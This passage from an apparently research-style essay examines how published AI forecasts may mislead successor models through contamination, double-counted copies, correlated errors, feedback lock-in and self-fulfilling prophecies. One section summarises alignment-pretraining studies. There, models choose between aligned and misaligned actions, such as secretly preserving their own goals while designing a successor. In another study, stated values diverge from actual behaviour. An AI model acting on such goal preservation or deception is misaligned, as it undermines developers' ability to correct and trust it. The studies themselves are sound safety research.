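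These models saw written reasons as well as numbers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) separated the two in a simpler task. Three small models estimated the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar. Seeing only the other models' numbers improved the estimates a little (0.24 standard deviations), and discussing the estimates helped more. Here too, copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

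A successor differs from its predecessor because it learns from newer text and may come from a different company. But if the two are closely related, these results suggest that the old forecast will do little to correct the successor's errors.

### Numbers remembered from training

A number in the prompt usually comes with a label and a date, and a researcher can delete it and ask again, as ForecastBench does with market prices. But a model may recall a number from training without its source or date. To see what the model would have answered without that number, the researcher would have to train another model on different text.

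For most old questions, a remembered forecast matters less than a remembered outcome. After an election, for example, the training text will usually mention the winner far more often than any one forecast. A model is most likely to repeat a remembered forecast on long-range questions that have attracted many forecasts and are still unresolved. ForecastBench's July 2024 forecasts for 2034 are an example. A model trained in 2030 could have seen hundreds of these forecasts, made by AI systems much weaker than those of 2026, and no outcomes. Distant events are also hard to predict, so the model may have little confidence in its own answer.

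Recurring questions could have the same effect. If a benchmark includes a question every few months on whether protests in Niger will increase, a later model may answer the newest version by repeating a forecast from an earlier one, even though the situation has changed.

No known experiment directly measures how much models repeat earlier forecasts they remember from training. Research on contamination, where a model's training text includes material about the test questions, is mostly about remembered outcomes, but it shows that it is hard for models to set aside what they have learned.

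In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Models that did this should have done about equally well on both groups, because human forecasters had found the groups almost equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks of each question.

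The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. Comparing models with different cutoffs provides a further check. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have learned the answers, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. The two scored similarly on questions whose answers neither could have learned.

The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the problem. Models trained to reason at length mentioned forbidden information slightly less often than the others but kept a larger advantage on the old questions (0.086 compared with 0.064). A successor could likewise write a sensible argument for a forecast of 80% that came from its predecessor, and a reader might not be able to tell.

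Models seem better at setting aside an outcome they have just read in the prompt. Jhang told models how everyday situations had turned out, then asked them to ignore this and estimate how likely the outcome had been. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they had not been told it, so if anything they overcorrected. The task is too different from the Metaculus questions for a direct comparison, but a model's ability to ignore information in the prompt does not show that it can ignore information it remembers.

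How much a model memorizes about something probably depends on how often its training text repeats it. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the advantage left after the instruction was largest for politics and geopolitics, at 0.111, and only 0.010 for business, a gap they attribute to differences in news coverage. A later model may therefore memorize nothing of a forecast on an obscure ForecastBench question, but it is more likely to memorize a famous AI's forecast of a war or a bank run that was repeated in hundreds of articles.

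Contamination can also distort comparisons between forecasters. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 254 resolved Manifold questions, without web access. Every model that could have seen some of the answers in training was more accurate on those questions than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On the initial set of 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models that run on a personal computer had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten larger commercial models. On questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

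Neither study can separate remembered outcomes from remembered forecasts, because pages on Metaculus and Manifold often contain both. Market prices also tend to approach the right answer as an event gets closer. The final Manifold prices in Douven's data had a Brier score of 0.098, so a model that had memorised only those prices would have looked much like one that knew most of the answers.

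## Overconfidence from counting the same evidence more than once

A model that treats a repeated forecast as independent evidence will become too confident. Suppose an event starts with an even chance, or odds of 1 to 1, and one report favours it three to one. The odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. Each further independent report multiplies the odds again, so two more of the same strength would raise them to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. If those two reports only repeat the first, the chance should stay at 75%, but a model that counts them as independent will still arrive at 96%.

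If the other two reports only repeat the first, the right forecast is still 75%. Forecasting 96% adds about 0.046 to the expected Brier score.

Suppose a later model estimates the chance of a run on a bank, starting from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An earlier model published a warning that should triple those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The later model's training text contains the warning, a newspaper story that quotes it and another model's summary of the story. If the later model counts all three as separate evidence, it triples the odds three times, to 27 to 9, and predicts a run with 75% probability when the evidence supports only 25%.

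Researchers often measure this overconfidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because evidence then adds instead of multiplying. A three-to-one report adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds, and repeating it should add nothing more.

Data incest is an older name for this error, used in estimation theory, which studies how to draw conclusions from noisy measurements. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) describes it as the unintentional reuse of information that people take to be independent, which leaves them biased and overconfident. It can happen without anyone repeating a number. For example, if Bob eats at a restaurant because Ann recommended it, and Ann sees him there, she may count his visit as independent evidence that the restaurant is good.

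*Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes an experiment with pairs of people. Communication patterns that can cause data incest, the unintended reuse of the same information, were common (79%), and people changed their decisions in 21% of cases. The researchers had no record of what each person had privately observed, so they couldn't be certain that this reuse caused the changes.

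### Whether language models count copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Most of the copies in a smaller sample were news agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only part of the collection and missed reworded copies.

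They then tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to rely on, and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
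|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models became much more likely to accept a claim when they saw copies of a report, and the note about the source made no significant difference. But ten identical reports had less effect than three, so acceptance didn't simply rise with the number of reports.

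Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but too strongly. If it had counted the three copies as one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did when it saw a single report. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. Without the note, it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. That would be a mistake if the wordings differed only because an AI had summarised the same story three times, but nothing in the prompt ruled out three separate reports.

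Metales and colleagues also tested a small model that kept training on the news, with a second model as the judge of which claims the small model would learn. In a test using real news articles with inserted claims, phi4 as the judge accepted 67% of the false claims when ten AI-written copies backed each one. That rate fell to 14% when the researchers showed it only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims about invented people that the small model learned fell from 93% to 26%.

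Most of the damage in this experiment came from the judge's decision, not from repetition during training. In a simpler version without a judge, the small model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it trained on each claim once. However, the training procedure replayed old claims, so the model could see a claim again even if it had been accepted only once. Pretraining usually has no judge that approves each claim, so these results don't show how much more forty copies of a forecast would sway a successor than one copy would.

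Copies are also hard to find once journalists have rewritten them. The method that caught most AI rewrites recognised only 17% of articles where two outlets had each written their own version of the same source material.

### Reports that are only partly dependent

A second report from the same source can add new evidence. An AI that forecasts the same bank run on Monday and again on Friday may have read new information in between, so its second forecast deserves some weight, though less than an independent one.

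Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much less in a set of puzzles. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that gave three reports each. Every report was right 65% of the time, but the researchers varied how strongly the errors within a source went together. When the three reports from a source agreed, they were worth this many independent reports:

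| Correlation within the source | Value of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (full copies) | 1 |

The prompt gave these correlations and everything else needed to calculate the exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the right probability in all but two of 2,976 puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three full copies of a report as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. If the report should raise a 50% probability to 65%, counting the copies this way would raise it to about 86%.

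Telling the model to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were full copies. But when the reports were independent, Opus and Sol did worse because they followed the instruction and ignored two-thirds of the reports. Their expected Brier scores rose by about 0.044, a third of the error a perfect reasoner would have made.

In a later test, the researchers withheld the correlations and described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435. Nobody could have reached the exact answer reliably without the correlations, so the misses don't show poor reasoning. The results suggest that for the best models, the harder problem is finding out how reports depend on each other.

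### Training a model to use provenance

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* tests whether training can teach small models to ignore reports that only repeat earlier ones. In one of its puzzles, a valve has a 65% chance of being open. Ava, who was right in eight of her ten earlier measurements, checks it and reports that it is open. Allowing for the small number of earlier measurements, her report triples the odds that the valve is open, which raises the chance to 85%. Then Cleo, who has read Ava's report but measured nothing, also reports that the valve is open. The right answer is still 85%, but a model that counted Cleo's report as another measurement like Ava's would give 94%.

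The researchers first trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on puzzles with the correct probabilities. They then added eight retellings to each test puzzle, one after another. Each retelling quoted the model's previous estimate, so the model was in effect reading its earlier forecasts. The retellings contained no new evidence, but the models' estimates still moved by an average of 1.01 and 1.11 units of log-odds. A move of one unit would, for example, take an estimate from 75% to 89%. The average ignores direction, so some of the movement may have been towards less confidence.

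Another version of the training also compared related puzzles. It penalised a model for changing its estimate after a retelling, and for changing it by the wrong amount after a new measurement. It also applied a smaller penalty for giving different answers when the same evidence came in a different order. The change in the estimate after eight retellings fell by 91% to 0.09 units for Qwen, and by 89% to 0.12 units for Phi.

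A model could avoid counting evidence twice by ignoring every report after the first, so the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same finding, where one was a retelling and the other a new measurement. With ordinary training, the difference between the models' responses to the two was only 3% and 7% as large as it should have been. After the provenance training, it was 78% and 77% as large. The models' errors on new measurements stayed about the same, so they had not just become less responsive.

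In the paper's three-round feedback simulation, the number of human retellings depended on the model's confidence. If people started with high trust in the model (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), an estimate of 60% led to one retelling, 75% to two and 95% to three. A model that became too confident therefore received more apparent confirmation in the next round. By the end, the estimates of models with ordinary training had moved by 1.33 and 1.10 units, compared with 0.38 and 0.10 for those with provenance training. The researchers chose the rule that set the number of retellings, so real people might respond differently.

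In all these tests, the prompts correctly stated which reports were retellings, so the models did not have to work this out. A model that mistook a retelling for a new measurement would count the same evidence twice, and one that made the opposite mistake would ignore evidence. A news story about Harbour Bank is unlikely to mention that its author "ran no new measurement", as Cleo's report did, so a successor would need provenance labels or some other way to identify retellings. The researchers have not tested the method on larger models, ordinary text or reports with missing provenance.

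### Several models with the same errors

Forecasts can rest on the same evidence even when no forecaster has copied another. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If a successor's training text contains three AI forecasts that agree, the three together may be little better as evidence than one alone.

Spiro compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on all 568 questions in the study, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

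The effect on accuracy follows from a short calculation. Let n forecasters each have errors with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

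*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With r = 0.77, three models count as 1.18 independent forecasters and ten count as 1.26.

| Number of forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.98 | 1.30 |

Adding more models never raises the number above 1/r, or about 1.3. (Spiro gives 1.3 for three models, which is slightly too high.) The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also leaves out any bias they share. If every model's forecasts are 10 points too high, their average is also 10 points too high.

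A correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence that the models share their mistakes than it appears. Two forecasters who each toss a coin to choose between 80% and 20%, on questions that resolve yes half the time, have no information in common. But both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.74. The formula still correctly predicts that averaging their forecasts will improve the Brier score only a little, but it does not show that their errors came from the same source. Spiro's figure for humans also comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions, so it may not be comparable with the figure for models.

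Tests with multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often with accurate models, and with models that shared a developer or a basic design. Accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

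Sharing a predecessor's mistakes could also make a successor easier to mislead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to adopt a source's wrong answer if it already seemed plausible to them. A predecessor that learned from similar text is likely to make errors that seem plausible to its successor.

### How preference training makes models more alike

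Some of the similarity may come from training after pretraining. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested one common method of this kind, direct preference optimization, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*.

They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this step. For each version, they ran several copies on the same questions and measured how often the copies were wrong together. The correlation between their errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. For ten copies of the larger model, that lowers the effective number of independent copies from about 1.9 to 1.3. The training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%.

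In a simulated betting market, groups of Llama 3.1 copies did no better than a single copy working alone. The single agent was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a group of ten and 69.6% for a group of 40. The correlation between models from different families was lower, at about 0.40, but ten forecasters with that correlation still count as only 2.2 independent ones.

Despite the paper's title, Begin and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rather than on forecasts. They gave the models one right and one wrong answer to each question. Models may share more errors on these questions than on others because their training data contains the same misconceptions. The result is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but weaker evidence that it explains the similarity between GPT-4o, Claude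 and Gemini.

Giving less weight to a group of similar models can raise or lower accuracy. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, combined the answers of 13 AI agents built on five base models. The largest group, six agents built on Llama 3.2, was the least accurate. Counting each group as roughly one vote raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 general-knowledge questions. But across thousands of other combinations, the same rule lowered accuracy when the largest group was also the most accurate, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two cases apart without knowing some correct answers. With 20 known answers, choosing the single best agent beat every method of combining the agents' answers on three of the four sets of questions.

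### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Evidence can also be counted more than once when a source and its readers learn from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that when people learn from an AI that is also learning from them, the group can become permanently certain of a false belief even though its members keep gathering good evidence.

In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines people's current beliefs and announces the result, and people combine the announcement with their own measurements. Nobody accounts for the AI's announcement already including their own beliefs.

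Let N be the total number of participants, so that there are N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means full trust. (These weights are separate from the influence strength λ of a published forecast.) The group settles on a false value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

On each trip around the loop, the total weight of a piece of evidence is multiplied by this product. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2. One person's measurement reaches the AI with a weight of 0.2, and each of the 100 people then gets it back from the AI with a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Across the group, the measurement now has four times its original weight, and after another trip it has 16 times. New measurements can't outweigh the early ones, because their total weight grows steadily while the weight of the early ones quadruples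 with each trip.

If both weights are 0.05, each trip leaves only a quarter of the original weight, so the repetition fades and the group converges on the truth. With 100 people, the boundary is at weights of 0.1. In simulations, the group converged on the right value just below the boundary, but every run just above it settled on a wrong one.

"False" here means any value other than exactly the right one. The group's final estimate is mostly an average of its early measurements, so it could be very close to the truth if there are many people and their measurements are unbiased. The stronger conclusion is that the group becomes far more certain than its evidence justifies, and later measurements can no longer correct its estimate.

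The condition for lock-in may also be harder to meet in practice than it looks, even when N is large. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets bigger, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion would counteract the loop. The calculation also depends on people treating the AI's view as independent of their own. If they subtracted their own contribution from the AI's view, they would not count it twice.

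For AI forecasts, the loop would run through published text. The two weights would be how much the later model trusts that text and how much the text's writers trust AI forecasts. The hypothesis doesn't specify either value.

### Evidence from simulations and ChatGPT users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano different opinions on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model, the "authority", read all their opinions, and the 100 copies consulted it before revising their own. On all four topics the opinions converged, usually near one end of the scale. But the copies received no outside evidence, and most of the topics had no clear right answer.

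For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They then measured how far apart the concepts were, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. If people were losing diversity of thought, these distances should have shrunk.

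The results were mixed. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The researchers could test three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and on their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures moved in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

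A sudden change on the date of a switch is better evidence than a gradual decline, because most other influences change slowly, but it doesn't establish the cause. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other events could have affected the trend and that they aren't certain why diversity fell. People may also have used a new version for different tasks without changing their opinions.

Even a clear fall in diversity would be only indirect evidence for the hypothesis. WildChat records what people wrote to a chatbot but doesn't show how confident they were or whether they were right. The study also did not test whether the newer models had learned from these users' earlier conversations.

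## When belief in AI accuracy rests on AI forecasts

A later model that has learned to trust AI forecasts may need to predict events that other AI forecasts will influence, or decide how far to trust its own forecasts. Both judgments depend partly on AI's reputation for accuracy, and that reputation comes partly from AI forecasts that influenced their own outcomes.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about an imagined AI that predicts the future. The LessWrong forum lists it first in its index of posts on *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*. A month later, John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* described how such a machine could make self-fulfilling forecasts without trying to.

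Maxwell's predictor has no information about how it works, only that its "predictions always seem to come true". To forecast an event that people will ask it about, it has to work out what it will announce and how people will react. It drafts a story about the future and revises it until the announcement matches what happens next in the story.

Suppose again that the chance of a run on Harbour Bank is 10% after any forecast below 50% and 80% after any higher one. The predictor first drafts an announcement of 60%, but depositors' reaction to it would make the chance 80%. A machine that is always right would not have announced 60%, so the predictor changes the announcement to 80%. The chance of a run after that announcement is also 80%, so the forecast is consistent and the predictor publishes it.

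If the first draft had said 40%, the same steps would have led to 10%, so the predictor's starting point can determine how likely a run is.

The danger depends on how people react. Suppose instead that publication moves the event's chance halfway from 10% to the forecast (λ = 0.5). A first draft of 80% would make the chance 45%, a revised draft of 45% would make it 27.5%, and further revisions would approach 10%. For any λ of at least 0 and below 1, the only forecast that stays correct once published is the chance the event would have had if nobody had seen a forecast. Maxwell's argument therefore works only if people react more strongly, for example by panicking when a forecast passes some threshold.

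There may also be no forecast that matches the chance it produces. If a forecast above 50% prompts a rescue that cuts the chance to 10%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 80%, then revising the forecast to match the resulting chance will make it alternate between 10% and 80% forever.

### Trusting another predictor

This can happen even if the predictor has no information about itself. Maxwell describes two predictors, A and B. A has records showing that B is extremely accurate, and it predicts that an important person will ask B for a forecast and act on the answer. A will tend to give low probability to stories in which nobody consults B or in which B is wrong. It adjusts its predictions of B's announcement and of the events that follow until they agree. A later model could be in the same position as A if its training text includes an earlier model's successful forecasts and reports that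 bankers or ministers consult AI.

Maxwell wrote out these steps for a reader who couldn't follow the argument, and conceded while doing so that the result would not happen "for sure". Changing B's announcement to fit the outcome may make the outcome a less believable reaction to it, and changing the outcome may make B wrong. A predictor that accepts only changes that improve the story could therefore get stuck before it reaches a consistent story. Maxwell still expects a good search to find one eventually, since consistent stories are among the most plausible.

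The argument assumes a predictor that drafts a whole story, judges its plausibility and revises it many times. A language model normally writes one token at a time and cannot change earlier ones, although a model that reasons at length can reconsider a draft before it answers. Maxwell suggests that beam search, which extends many partial texts at once and drops the least probable, could have a similar effect. If each partial text contained a different forecast by B, beam search would drop those in which B was wrong and keep any in which B's forecast had caused the outcome.

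The argument also depends on a very strong belief in B's accuracy. A record of real forecasts would not show that B is "always" right. If B's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, a story in which B forecasts an 80% chance that the bank fails and the bank survives isn't strange enough to reject.

Maxwell's argument doesn't require training to reward self-fulfilling forecasts, because a model can learn from old text that AI forecasts come true and then use that belief after training ends. In the comments on Maxwell's earlier post, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, Lukas Finnveden argued that training would favour such forecasts if they affected the data used to score the predictor. Ordinary pretraining doesn't meet that condition.

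Repeated use could have a similar effect even without trust. Demski gives the example of a person who keeps asking a predictor what they will do next and often does what it predicts. The predictor learns which predictions work best as suggestions, the person's behaviour becomes more regular, and the forecasts improve, even if neither aims for this.

### Whether a model applies the belief to itself

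A model could believe that AI forecasts are accurate without drawing any conclusion about its own. Maxwell and the commenter evhub disagreed about a similar question in the comments on the earlier post. Evhub argued that training favours simple models, and that a model would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the Predict-O-Matic as part of the world. The model would then treat the Predict-O-Matic as itself. Maxwell replied that a person can expect every stapler to work the same way without thinking they are all one stapler.

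A successor may not need to solve this puzzle, because developers and users often tell a model that it is an AI. Researchers can test whether it then behaves as its training text says AIs behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in one set and misbehaved in the other, for example by deceiving people or seeking power.

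They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers would want. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The extra documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

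| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even in situations the documents didn't cover, while documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect limited to the situations they covered. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, including examples of safe behaviour. When prompted to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

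But models don't always take on the behavior described in their training data. After the further training, the model given extra documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one given only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each version, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

The effect may be weaker in more capable models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, then trained it to reason. The documents still changed its choices on Tice and colleagues' questions in the expected direction, though by less. In conversations and agentic tasks, reading about good AI rather than bad AI made no consistent difference. The effect of text about AI forecasting might last better, because new forecasting questions often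 closely resemble old ones, but OpenAI did not test this.

Studies also disagree about when such text has the most influence. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents near the end of pretraining. After the further training, the misaligned share was 15.2% for a model that saw them only in the last 1% of its earlier training, and 13.2% for one that saw them throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Adding them from the beginning worked better than adding them only in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

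### From conduct to confidence

These experiments show that text about AI can change what a model does when told it is an AI. They are only indirect evidence about a model's confidence, since the models chose between actions and did not give probabilities. A model might learn that AIs are honest without changing any of its forecasts.

A model's belief in its own accuracy makes a difference when other evidence disagrees with its estimate. Suppose the model's own estimate is 80% and a market price is 60%. If the model gives its own estimate a quarter of the weight, it will answer 65%, and if it gives that estimate three quarters, it will answer 75%. The belief alone doesn't determine the number, since a model that estimates 65% and trusts that estimate completely will answer 65%.

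Overconfident forecasts could have another cause. A successor might give extreme numbers because its predecessor's published forecasts were extreme, even if it had no belief about their accuracy. Someone who saw only the successor's forecasts could not tell whether imitation or self-trust had produced them.

Asking the model what it believes might not answer the question either. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for imaginary trading voyages. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, first learned from 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules even when this cost more. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the ship that fit the rules was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

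In a second fine-tuning run, 164 of the examples, or 2%, were replaced with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation the two versions showed about equal knowledge of the rules and were about equally likely to say they preferred following them to making a profit. A successor model might likewise say that AI forecasts deserve little trust but still give its own a lot of weight, or the reverse.

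Baines and colleagues also found that models learned more from examples than from descriptions. The fine-tuning contained no examples of two of the charter's seven rules, so the models had to rely on the earlier documents for those. When the researchers replaced the documents' examples of those two rules with descriptions of dispatchers who followed the rules, the models learned them less well. If forecasting works the same way, thousands of published AI forecasts could affect a successor's forecasts more than articles praising AI accuracy would.

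### Checking a gauge against itself

Even a later model that weighs its training text carefully needs some reason to think AI forecasts are reliable. Philosophers have long asked whether a source's own statements can provide that reason.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person can check by looking, but using many such checks to show that eyesight is reliable would itself rely on eyesight. A camera would not solve the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph. Nobody could accept the argument's premises without already trusting eyesight, even though the conclusion isn't one of those premises. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

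*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) retells the best-known example, which comes from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works and has no other way to tell how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads full, so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and concludes that it is reliable.

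Vogel calls this bootstrapping. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* discusses Stewart Cohen's version, which uses coloured cards. A person sees that a card looks red, concludes that it is red, and counts this as a success for their colour vision. After enough cards, they conclude that their colour vision is reliable, though they have never tested it independently.

Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but they disagree about why. Barnett argues that she had no good reason to believe its readings. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, instead faults her procedure because it could never have shown the gauge to be unreliable. On this view, an investigation that cannot count against a claim cannot support it either. Titelbaum imagines a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell stories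 of his conquests, inventing them if he has none, so the king will hear the same kind of stories either way.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains a problem with a strict rule against such reasoning. If people must know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, they will need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second, and will eventually run out of sources. Alston therefore accepts that a circular argument can justify people in trusting their senses, provided their senses really are reliable. But he points out that a crystal-ball gazer could make the same conditional claim, so the claim does not help anyone decide which sources to trust.

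### How far the analogy goes

AI forecasts are easier to check than eyesight because their outcomes can be established without relying on the forecasts. The Office for National Statistics, for example, doesn't use an AI's forecast to work out its growth figures. A record that compares forecasts with such outcomes can therefore show that the forecaster was wrong.

A successor could still make Roxanne's mistake when the text gives no outcome. Suppose it reads that an AI gave an event in 2028 a 90% chance, finds no report of what happened, and infers from the forecast that the event probably took place. If it then counts the event as another success for AI forecasting, it is checking the forecast against itself. Something similar could happen when an AI resolves a question using articles that presented the forecast as fact.

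Performative forecasts, which influence the outcomes they predict, create a different problem. If someone added or drained fuel every morning until the tank matched Roxanne's gauge, a dipstick would confirm every reading, even if the needle moved at random. The dipstick measurements would be genuine, but they would not show whether the gauge could measure fuel.

The same is true of a forecast record when λ is 1. At lower values, the outcomes still carry some information about foresight. In the earlier example, forecaster A knows whether an event has an 80% or a 20% chance, while forecaster B tosses a coin to choose between those numbers for events that would otherwise have a 50% chance. The table shows how often events happen after B says 80%. It also shows roughly how many of A's outcomes an ideal observer who knew λ would need to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they came from A rather than B.

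| Influence strength (λ) | Events that happen after B says 80% | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 55 |
| 0.9 | 77% | 1,140 |
| 1 | 80% | No number is enough |

The record is circular only to the extent that the forecasts produced the outcomes. When λ is 0.3, it takes about twice as many outcomes to recognise foresight as when λ is 0, and a large collection could easily supply them. When λ is near 1, even a thousand resolved questions may not be enough.

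However, a successor usually won't know λ, and more outcomes of the same kind won't reveal it. If events forecast 10 points higher are 3 points more likely in the record, either foresight alone or influence alone could explain this. To tell these apart, the successor needs evidence that doesn't derive from the forecasts whose reliability is in question. Obscure forecasts, such as the ForecastBench entries about Niger, can provide some, while a famous AI's correct warning about a bank provides much less.

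## Whether new outcomes correct the error

Misplaced trust in old forecasts should fade, because new events keep revealing which forecasts were wrong. This is a serious objection to the idea that an error could pass from one AI model to the next indefinitely. A simple calculation mostly supports the objection, although correction can be slow and in some cases fails.

### How fast an error fades

Suppose a bank would have a 10% chance of a run every year if nobody published a forecast. An AI model publishes a forecast of 30%, an error of 20 percentage points. Each year, a new model publishes its own forecast, giving weight w to the last published forecast and 1 − w to fresh evidence, such as recent outcomes at similar banks with similar forecasts. The weight on the last forecast makes the new one partly a forecast echo. The fresh evidence is accurate, but it reflects the chance of a run after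 the old forecast has changed it.

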